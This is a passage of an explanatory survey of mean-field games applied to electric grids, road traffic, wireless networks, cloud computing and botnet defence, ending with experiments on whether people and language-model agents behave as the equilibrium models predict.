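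Kizilkale and colleagues call their approach prescriptive, as does Bauso. Both choose the costs that devices minimise, so the equilibrium describes how well-designed software would behave rather than predicting what households want. An owner who overrides a heater stays warm while other homes make up the difference. If 10% of homes did this in the example above, the rest would have to cool by 1.11 °C on average instead of 1 °C. The pressure would rise automatically to make this happen, so the average temperature alone would not reveal that anyone was opting out. Customers would need compensation for the discomfort, and the aggregator would need a way to check that their devices respond.

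Forecast errors shared by all households are a greater risk to the grid than independent ones. If the demand of each of 10 million households differs from its forecast by an independent error of 0.5 kW, the total is typically off by only 1.6 MW. If a cold front raises every household's demand 0.05 kW above its forecast, the total is off by 500 MW. In the 2013 charging model, other demand is assumed to be known in advance. In their first 2010 paper, Ma and colleagues suggest repeating the negotiation during the night with updated forecasts, which would also help if a power station failed or some of the expected cars did not plug in. Repeating the negotiation requires more communication than making a single plan the evening before, and each round has to converge before conditions change again.

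## Road traffic, communication networks and computer security

Vehicles on the road, phones and computers affect one another through congestion, interference and infection, which are more direct than the price or utility signal that mainly links electric cars and heaters. A model of these interactions has to specify how the crowd affects each player, and the accuracy of its predictions depends on that specification.

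### Drivers who choose a road at every junction

Wardrop's model divides a steady flow of traffic among routes, so it can't represent a rush hour, when the same road is slow at eight and empty at ten. Earlier mean-field routing models included time, but they moved every car one road further per step and treated congestion as a cost instead of a delay. Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues (2021) point out in *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion* that a driver's cost in such a model can differ from the travel time, and they use a model in which congestion slows the cars down.

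A driver's state consists of the current road, the time left until reaching its end, and the destination. The driver's only action is to choose the next road at a junction. When a driver enters a road, the time needed to reach its end is set according to x, the share of all vehicles on that road at that moment. A common formula for this time is t₀(1 + α(x/c)^β), where t₀ is the travel time when the road is empty, c is its capacity, and α and β are positive constants. Drivers want to arrive as early as possible. The mean field affects them only through the share of vehicles on each road at each time.

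In equilibrium, each driver chooses the next road according to probabilities, and no other route would be faster. Cabannes and colleagues prove that drivers with the same origin, destination and departure time therefore have the same travel time. This extends Wardrop's condition to traffic that changes over time.

### How a new road can slow everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which adding a road makes every trip longer. In the version that Cabannes and colleagues use, everyone leaves A for D at time 0 and can go through B or C. The roads from A to B and from C to D each take 1 + x, where x is the share of drivers on that road. The roads from A to C and from B to D always take 2. In equilibrium half the drivers take each route, and every trip takes 1.5 + 2 = 3.5.

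A new road then opens from B to C and takes 0.25 to drive. The first driver to use it reaches C at time 1.75, before anyone else, finds the road from C to D empty and arrives at 2.75. Others follow, until half the drivers use the new road and a quarter stay on each old route. The roads from A to B and from C to D then carry three quarters of the drivers each and take 1.75. All three routes take 3.75, so everyone is slower than before, but nobody can save time by returning to an old route.

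### How many vehicles are enough

The error of the mean-field strategy is easy to calculate for a variant of Pigou's two-road example. One road always takes 2, and the other takes 1 + 2x, where x is the share of drivers using it. In equilibrium, each driver picks either road with probability ½. If N drivers do this, any one of them could save 1/(2N) on average by always taking the first road instead, which is 0.025 with 20 vehicles and 0.005 with 100. The formula that Cabannes and colleagues derive for such a network measures what drivers could gain by switching after seeing the others' choices. This gain falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√N, from about 0.09 with 20 vehicles to 0.04 with 100.

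They conclude that the mean-field strategy is almost an equilibrium with more than about 20 vehicles on the two roads and more than about 30 on Braess's network. On Braess's network, they regard an average gain of 0.05 on a trip of 3.75 as excellent. They also solved a version of this network with 250 vehicles, two destinations and several departure times.

The main benefit of the mean-field approach is speed. Guo and Laurière reran the comparison on Braess's network. With 50 vehicles, 20 updates took about 120 seconds with a standard algorithm for the finite game and 0.076 seconds with mirror descent on the mean-field game. The time for the finite game rose steeply with the number of vehicles, while the time for the mean-field game stayed roughly constant. The comparison doesn't show how long each method needs to reach the same accuracy.

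The largest test used the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard benchmark with 76 roads. Cabannes and colleagues sent 7,000 vehicles from one junction to another and 7,000 the opposite way, all at time 0. After 100 iterations of mirror descent, a driver could still save 1.55 on average on a trip of about 27, or nearly 6%. Some vehicles arrived later than others that had left the same place at the same time, so this was not an equilibrium. The 1.55 is for the mean-field game, because calculating the possible gain with 14,000 individual vehicles required too much computation. Cabannes and colleagues took the roads and their delay functions from a public dataset but invented the trips.

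The weakest assumption is that a vehicle's time on a road depends only on the traffic at the moment it enters. In the model, a driver who enters just after a crowd has left may overtake vehicles ahead, and a full road doesn't block the road behind it. Cabannes and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

The assumption can also make travel times jump. On Braess's network, drivers who use the new road reach C at time 2, the same time as drivers coming directly from A. If 74% of drivers instead of 75% took the road from A to B, those using the new road would reach C slightly before the others, share the last road only with one another at first, and arrive at about 3.5 instead of 3.75. The theorems that guarantee an equilibrium assume that costs change continuously with drivers' policies, but here they do not. Spreading out the departures would soften such jumps.

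Accidents are common noise, and drivers in this model can't change route in response to them because their policies depend only on the time and their own state.

### Drones and robots

Models of moving crowds can also serve as a starting point for modelling swarms of robots. *Machine Learning Methods for Large Population Games with Applications in Operations Research* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2024) describes one for pedestrians on a grid. The state is a walker's cell, the action is a step to a neighbouring cell, and the mean field is the share of walkers in each cell. The mean field can affect rewards because walkers may want to be near the crowd's average position, dislike crowded cells, or find it harder to move through them. In equilibrium, each walker takes the best route given how the whole crowd moves. The paper's examples are simulated, so they test the algorithms but not physical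 robots.

One difficulty in applying this to drones is that a swarm usually has one owner, who wants the best result for the whole group. Finding that result is the planner's problem of mean-field control, and the equilibrium of a mean-field game can be worse for the group than the planner's solution.

The second difficulty is that averages describe small swarms poorly. If 50 drones are spread at random over 25 cells, each cell contains two on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Even in a large swarm, whether two drones collide depends on their exact positions, not on the average density. A density forecast can guide the swarm around a busy area, but each drone still needs sensors to avoid its neighbours. A gust that hits the whole swarm is common noise, and would make a forecast from before take-off inaccurate.

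### Phones that interfere with one another

Power control in wireless networks was one of the problems that led engineers to mean-field games. In *Individual and Mass Behaviour in Large Population Stochastic Wireless Power Control Problems*, Huang, Caines and Malhamé (2003) consider a network in which all phones transmit on the same frequencies at the same time, so each phone's signal interferes with the others. A phone has to transmit strongly enough for the base station to understand it, but transmitting too strongly makes the other phones harder to hear.

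A phone's state consists of its current power and its attenuation, which is how much the signal weakens on the way to the base station. Attenuation fluctuates randomly around a long-run level. The action is how fast to raise or lower the power. If R is the strength at which the base station receives the phone's signal and R̄ is the average over all phones, the phone's cost per unit of time is

[R − γ(R̄ + η)]² + r·(rate of change of power)².

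Here η is background noise, γ is the required signal-to-interference ratio (between 0 and 1), and r is the weight on abrupt changes of power. This resembles the moving-target game because each phone steers towards a multiple of the population average plus a constant.

If changing power carried no penalty, all phones would reach their target, so R̄ = γ(R̄ + η), which gives R̄ = γη/(1 − γ). With η = 0.25, R̄ is 0.375 for γ = 0.6 and 2.25 for γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9, most of the power only overcomes interference from other phones that have also raised their power.

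A central controller minimising the total cost would need every phone's attenuation to set the power of any one phone. In the mean-field solution, each phone needs only its own attenuation and power, and a precomputed forecast of R̄.

Huang and colleagues first prove that this approach works in a simpler linear model without random attenuation. The most a player can gain by deviating shrinks as the population grows, and the cost differs from the central optimum by an amount of order γ². In a numerical example with γ = 0.6, the average settles at 0.333, slightly below the target of 0.35, because staying at the target would take more effort. For the actual power-control problem, they prove that a suitable joint solution to the equations for the forecast and the best response would be an approximate equilibrium for a large number of phones, but they don't prove that such a solution exists.

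The numerical results all come from the linear model, with no simulation of a phone network. The weakest assumption is that all phones require the same signal quality and have the same attenuation statistics. Attenuation differs between a phone next to the base station and one at the edge of its range. A model with several populations could represent such differences.

### Sharing a cloud

Customers of a cloud provider compete for processors and memory much as phones compete for a frequency band. In *Cloud networking mean field games*, Hanif, Tembine and colleagues study users who each choose how much to request and whose payoff depends on that amount and on total demand. They prove that a simple algorithm leads to a Nash equilibrium, even though each user learns only the average request. *Service Function Chaining in MEC* (2021) applies a similar model to edge computing, which uses small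 data centres close to the users. Its players are programs that request processing power, storage or transmission capacity. Both games are one-shot, so no state changes over time.

For example, suppose N users share N units of capacity in proportion to their requests. A unit of capacity is worth 1 to a user, and each unit requested costs 0.5. In the mean-field equilibrium, the average request is 2, so each user receives one unit, pays 1 and gains nothing. If everyone requested half as much, they would all receive the same capacity for less, but each user could then gain by requesting more. With N users, the equilibrium request is 2(1 − 1/N) and each user gains 1/N. The mean-field limit is a close approximation with 100 users, who each gain 0.01. If the payments go to the provider, they are revenue rather than waste, but in the limit the users are no better off than without the service.

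In serverless computing, customers upload small programs, called functions, and the provider runs them on a shared cluster whenever something triggers them, so demand varies over time. Mao, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *A Mean-Field Game Approach to Cloud Resource Management with Function Approximation*, combine a mean-field game with reinforcement learning for self-interested users of such a cluster. They report that the method scales to many users and significantly outperforms several alternatives in how quickly functions run and how efficiently the cluster is used. However, a policy can do well on both measures even if individual users could still gain by deviating from it.

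In *Decentralized Scheduling and Dynamic Pricing for Edge Computing*, Wang, Ye and Lui (2023) also consider an operator that adjusts prices as demand changes. This operator corresponds to the large player of an earlier section because it affects every user at once. A customer that accounts for, say, a third of a cluster's load is also a large player. A sale that raises many customers' demand at once would be common noise.

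### Whether to defend a computer

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal, called the herder, controls without the owners' knowledge. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan (2015), in *Mean-field-game model for Botnet defense in Cyber-security*, model owners who decide whether to pay for protection. Each computer is either infected or healthy and either defended or undefended, which gives four states. Each owner chooses whether to keep or change the level of defence. The mean field is the share of computers in each state.

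In the simplest version, a healthy computer becomes infected at the rate

v·q + β·(infected share),

where v is the herder's effort. The first term represents direct attacks and the second represents infection by other computers. Defence lowers q and may lower β. Infected computers recover at a constant rate ρ. Owners pay k_D per unit of time for defence and lose k_I per unit of time while infected.

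Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan look for stationary equilibria and assume that owners can change their defence quickly. If defence doesn't speed up recovery, paying for it while infected is pointless, so owners either never defend or defend only while healthy. Let b be the infection rate of an undefended computer and a that of a defended one. A computer that is never defended is infected for a fraction b/(b + ρ) of the time. Comparing the average costs of the two strategies shows that defence is worthwhile if

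k_D/k_I < (b − a)/(b + ρ).

Both a and b depend on the infected share, so an owner's best choice depends on what the others do.

In an illustrative example, direct attacks infect undefended computers at a rate of 2.25 a month and defended ones at 0.05. Defence doesn't stop infection by other computers, which adds the infected share of all computers to both rates. Infected computers recover at a rate of 1 a month. Infection costs 10 a month and defence costs 6.

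| What the other owners do | Infected share | Monthly cost without defence | Monthly cost of defending while healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defend | 75% | 7.50 | 7.78 |
| Defend while healthy | 20% | 7.10 | 6.80 |

Both rows are equilibria. If most computers are infected, a defended computer soon catches the infection from them, so paying for defence gives its owner little protection. If few are infected, direct attacks are the main danger, and defence stops almost all of them. Everyone is better off in the second equilibrium, but no owner can move the whole population there alone.

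The price of defence determines which equilibria exist. In this example there are two if the price is between 5.5 and about 6.4. If owners are defending at a price of 6 and it rises to 6.5, they stop, and they do not resume until it falls below 5.5. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan derive such thresholds in general and call them phase transitions. They find that if defence also affects recovery, there can be up to four stable equilibria, one for each combination of what owners do while healthy and while infected.

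The result is different if defence mainly stops infection by other computers. Suppose direct attacks infect healthy computers at a rate of 0.25, whether or not they are defended. Infection by other computers adds four times the infected share to this rate for undefended computers and nothing for defended ones. At a price of 6, defence is worthwhile if nobody else has it, but not if everyone else does, because few computers are then infected by others. There is therefore no equilibrium in which all owners defend or none do. In equilibrium, about 44% of owners defend their computers while healthy, 47% of computers are infected, and both strategies cost 6.80.

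Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan use no data on real botnets or owners, and they don't establish whether a finite population that keeps adjusting its defence would stay near these equilibria. Computer scientists now use the model to test algorithms, as Hofgard and colleagues did with their neural network, but these tests don't show whether owners behave as the model describes. The weakest assumption is that owners know whether their computers are infected and can base their strategies on that, because a botnet works by keeping most of them unaware.

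### Why the attacker is a large player

So far the herder's effort v has been constant, as in the equilibria that Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan solve and the version that Dayanıklı and Laurière present, but a herder can choose it. Suppose all owners in the first example defend while healthy, and the herder reduces direct attacks by 20%. The infected share first falls from 20% to 18%. Defending now costs an owner 6.72 a month and not defending costs 6.65, so owners stop defending. The infected share then rises to 72%, which gives the herder more than three times as many computers as before, with less effort.

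Because the herder changes the risk for every computer at once, a model can't treat the herder as one more anonymous member of the population. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan formulate, but don't solve, a game in which the herder earns an income that depends on the state of the computers and pays for effort. The herder in that game takes the owners' strategies as given, and so expects weaker attacks to infect fewer computers and would overlook the opportunity in the example. A Stackelberg leader would find it by anticipating how the owners will respond.

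*Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) describes an earlier model that takes the attacker's strategy into account but has just two players, the group of criminals and the group of defending owners. If the owners act as one player, they can choose the better of the two equilibria in the table, whereas independent owners may remain stuck in the worse one.

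## Whether people and AI agents behave as the models predict

In a mean-field equilibrium, every player forecasts the mean field correctly and responds optimally to that forecast. Engineers can write car-charging software that does this. Pedestrians, commuters and general-purpose AI agents do not follow such a program, so only observation can show whether they come close. Observing their combined behaviour is not enough, because a crowd may have roughly the predicted distribution even if most of its members forecast badly or miss chances to gain.

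### Pedestrians who step aside early

Most simulations of dense crowds assume that people look no further ahead than their next collision. In *Pedestrians in static crowds are not grains, but game players*, Bonnemain, Butano and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption against experiments in which a cylinder moved through a standing crowd of about 2.5 people per square metre. People mostly stepped sideways, into the denser areas beside the cylinder's path, so the crowd became thinner in front of the cylinder and behind it.

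Discs that only push one another, like grains, pile up in front of the cylinder. Simulated pedestrians who foresee just their next collision mostly walk away ahead of it. Bonnemain and colleagues then tried a mean-field game that penalizes players for moving fast, for standing in a dense spot and, very heavily, for being where the cylinder is. Stepping aside takes some effort and briefly puts a player in a denser crowd, but walking away from an obstacle that never turns takes effort for as long as it follows. Players who consider their total future penalties therefore step aside, and the simulated densities and movements resemble those of the real crowd.

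Bonnemain and colleagues call the match semi-quantitative. They chose the model's two free parameters to fit the data and judged the result by eye. A stricter test would fit the parameters at one crowd density and predict the response at another. *Modeling of obstacle avoidance by a dense crowd as a Mean-Field Game* (2024) reports that the experiments covered several densities, so this test should be possible.

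This is better evidence of foresight than of equilibrium, because someone who saw where the cylinder was heading might step aside even with only a vague idea of what their neighbours would do.

### Two roads in the laboratory

In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues paid groups of 18 people, mostly students, to choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The travel time was 6 + 2n on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of drivers on that road. Both times are 30 when 12 people use the main road and 6 use the side road.

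The average flow was close to equilibrium. Over 12 sessions, the average number of people on the side road was 5.98 when they learned only their own travel time and 6.06 when they learned the times on both roads. Random choice doesn't explain this result. If everyone had tossed a coin, about nine people would have been on the side road, with a travel time of 39, compared with 24 on the other road.

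Participants kept changing roads throughout, with between four and five of the 18 switching in an average round. The number on the side road had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.9 in every session. These fluctuations made the average trip about 3% longer than in equilibrium. People who switched more often earned less. About 44% of participants tended to leave a road after a slow trip, while 14% tended to leave after a fast one, which makes sense if they expected others to crowd onto it.

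The game also has an equilibrium in which all players randomise with the same probabilities, but Selten and colleagues reject it as an explanation because it implies 72% more switching than they observed. A simple learning model, in which players favour choices that have worked well so far, reproduced the main results without any player computing an equilibrium.

Experiments on market entry, in which people decide whether to enter a market with limited capacity, show a similar pattern. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites work by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues in which total entry came close to the efficient level, although individual choices remained hard to predict. People may reach equilibrium more easily when it doesn't require them to make different choices. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) describes a later experiment by Rapoport and colleagues in which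 groups of 18 people choosing routes through a network converged to an equilibrium where everyone takes the same route.

### Commuters in Singapore

Real commuters have many more routes to choose from than laboratory subjects, and no experimenter tells them the delays. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) analysed the morning trips of 15,875 students in Singapore, who carried location sensors for up to four days. Among students who used the same means of transport every day, 94% also took the same route. Traffic was therefore stable, but students who keep to a route out of habit are not necessarily choosing their best response to the traffic.

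Monnot and colleagues looked for missed opportunities by comparing each student with the fastest one who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time, using the same means of transport. Excluding the fastest students, the median gap was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was about 6 minutes, on trips that averaged 29 minutes.

Part of this gap would exist even in equilibrium. If two students take the same road and their travel times vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the slower trip takes 3.4 minutes longer on average. But the comparison leaves out any faster route that nobody in the group used. Some students may also have preferred a cheaper trip or one with friends.

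The recorded trips took 1.34 times as long as they would have in free-flowing traffic. No planner could make them faster than that free-flowing time, so the price of anarchy is at most 1.34, compared with a theoretical worst case of 2.15 for a common type of delay function. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), estimated 1.11 to 1.22. But 1.34 combines a ratio of 1.18 for public transport with one of 1.86 for cars. Routing games are mainly about cars, and the data for cars are consistent with considerable inefficiency.

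### AI agents that exchange opinions

AI agents are easier to study because researchers can run the same population thousands of times. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated over 10,000 communities of language-model agents, most with 32 members. Over eight rounds, the agents exchanged messages about a mathematics problem or a political statement, each with two possible answers, +1 and −1. Each pair of agents had a friendly tie, an unfriendly tie or no contact.

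The researchers adapted a model of magnetism in which neighbouring atoms tend to align. In its basic form, agent i gives the answer +1 in the next round with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ + gᵢ.

Here sⱼ is agent j's current answer, Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none, β is the strength of social influence, and gᵢ is agent i's own leaning. A version with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly ties predicted the next round's answers with 75 to 86% accuracy, on a scale where assuming that no agent changes its answer scores 50%. A mean-field version, in which agents respond to the community's average opinion instead of their own contacts, scored 54 to 74%.

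This is not a mean-field game, although the formula looks like the softened choice rule used to compute equilibria. The agents receive no payoffs, so there is no best response and no exploitability to measure. They react to the latest messages and do not plan for later rounds. The model's accuracy is evidence that the agents' collective behaviour is fairly regular, but it does not show that they optimise.

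### AI agents on two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had AI agents and people choose between two identical roads. Each road takes 20 + 80x minutes, where x is the share of players on it. The equilibrium is an even split, in which both roads take 60 minutes and nobody has a reason to switch. In the main experiment, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, played 60 rounds. The agents always knew their own recent travel times, and the researchers used four different messages to vary what else they learned each day. Groups of 20 people played a 40-round version with two of those messages.

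| Daily message | AI agents, average minutes | People, average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | not tested |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 | 62.0 |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 | not tested |
| The same, plus a warning that others may switch to it | 95 | 61.8 |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road because they expected the other to fill up. When 47 agents took one road and 3 took the other, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching. Exploitability was therefore 69 minutes, and the pattern was still there after 100 rounds.

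The outcome depends heavily on the model and the prompt. The warning added only 3 to 5 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, trips with the warning averaged 70 to 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even without the warning. Ezaki and colleagues note that every prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to second-guess one another.

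Other experiments ended closer to equilibrium. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 simulated commuters all chose the same route on the first day but settled into a Wardrop equilibrium within 20 days. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents decided whether to visit a bar that is only pleasant when it isn't too full, and attendance hovered slightly above capacity, according to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026). Agents can also miss equilibrium by being too cooperative. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), Yao, Chen and Zhang found that agents tended to cooperate when sharing a network's capacity and when playing competing firms that choose how much to produce.

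### Why copies of one model err together

Averaging removes only independent errors. Copies of one model have the same training and often read the same message, so they tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose a cue, such as yesterday's traffic report, is equally likely to suggest road A or road B, and each agent follows it with probability 80%. Each agent then uses A half the time, but on any given day about 80% or about 20% of the population is on A. Because the cue acts as common noise, the share on A varies about as much with a million agents as it would with three agents who toss coins independently. If the agents instead lean the same way every day, as they did after the warning, their distribution is easy to predict but far from equilibrium.

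In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency with open-ended tasks such as naming a city. When they rewarded pairs for giving different answers, two copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. When they rewarded matching answers, copies agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. The models often explained correctly that they should pick an obscure answer, but then picked the same one.

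Knowing that the other players are copies of itself doesn't reliably help a model. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did better than the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games, but several smaller models came close to the worst possible result when the two copies had to choose differently. In a congestion game between small teams, eight of the 11 smaller models did worse than equilibrium. The researchers did not test the two stronger models in teams because of the cost.

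A stronger AI model can do worse than a weaker one when many players use it. In the minority game, players choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, mixed copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro with copies of the weaker Flash-Lite in groups of 11. A single Pro agent had a small and noisy advantage. With two or three Pro agents the advantage was gone, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, and few choices followed the number, according to the logs. This was a pilot with one pair of models.

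Diversity among agents helps more. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies agreed less often when they had different personas or more random output, and that pairs of different models agreed less than pairs of copies. On the two roads, Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to five of the 20 agents and the travel times to the rest. The average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everybody did. However, the actions of different models are still partly correlated. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated financial markets, the correlation between agents' actions grows with their capability.

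### How much rationality the predictions need

Most of these players do not forecast and optimise as the theory assumes. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Moll (2025) argues that economists should stop assuming that people do. Households care about interest rates, which depend on everyone's savings. To forecast interest rates correctly, a household would have to forecast the entire distribution of wealth, which it otherwise has no reason to care about.

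This objection is strongest when there is common noise. Without it, people may learn the mean field's path from experience, as commuters learn when the roads are busy. Moll and Lenya Ryzhik take up the problem in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (2026).

Economists have long replied that predictions about the whole population can survive individual errors. Fehr and Tyran (2005) conclude in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* that whether they do depends on how players respond to one another. A rational minority may be enough to produce the rational outcome if players want to do the opposite of what others do, but a little irrationality can change the outcome a great deal if they want to do the same as others.

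Two earlier examples illustrate the difference. In the two-channel game, 2/3 of the devices are on channel A in equilibrium. If two thirds of the devices picked a channel at random, half of them would be on A, and the remaining third could restore the equilibrium by all choosing A. In the moving-target game with c = T = 1, suppose 5% of players stay where they started, at 1, and the rest take this into account. If players want to finish opposite the crowd (s = −1), the average final state rises only from 0.33 to 0.36. If they want to finish at 1.9 times the average, the average final state falls from 10 to 5.4.

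Ezaki and colleagues observed such a correction, and its limits, in 20-player groups that combined people with AI agents. All of them received the warning. With 5 and 10 agents, trips averaged about 61 and 62 minutes respectively, because people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, the five people were too few to balance the roads, and the average rose to 71 minutes. People averaged 44 minutes and agents 80.

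Even in congestion games, errors do not always cancel. *The route to chaos in routing games*, by Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, studies a common learning rule that gradually shifts drivers towards faster routes. As total demand rises, traffic starts to oscillate and eventually becomes chaotic and very inefficient, even when each driver has a negligible effect on it.

Average flows alone often cannot show whether people are rational or their errors cancel out. The human groups on the two roads averaged about 62 minutes, as would 20 people who chose their road by tossing a coin. In a more informative experiment, the roads would have different delays and players would know in advance that one road will lose half its capacity in round 50. Players who forecast correctly and optimise would change their routes in that round, while players who learn only from experience would take several more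 rounds to adjust. Asking players each round how many drivers they expect on each road would test their forecasts directly.

Researchers could also run the moving-target game with both s = −1 and s = 1.9. If people forecast and optimise, their average should be close to the prediction in both versions. If aggregate predictions hold only because other players offset the errors, the average should be close to the prediction when s = −1 and far from it when s = 1.9.
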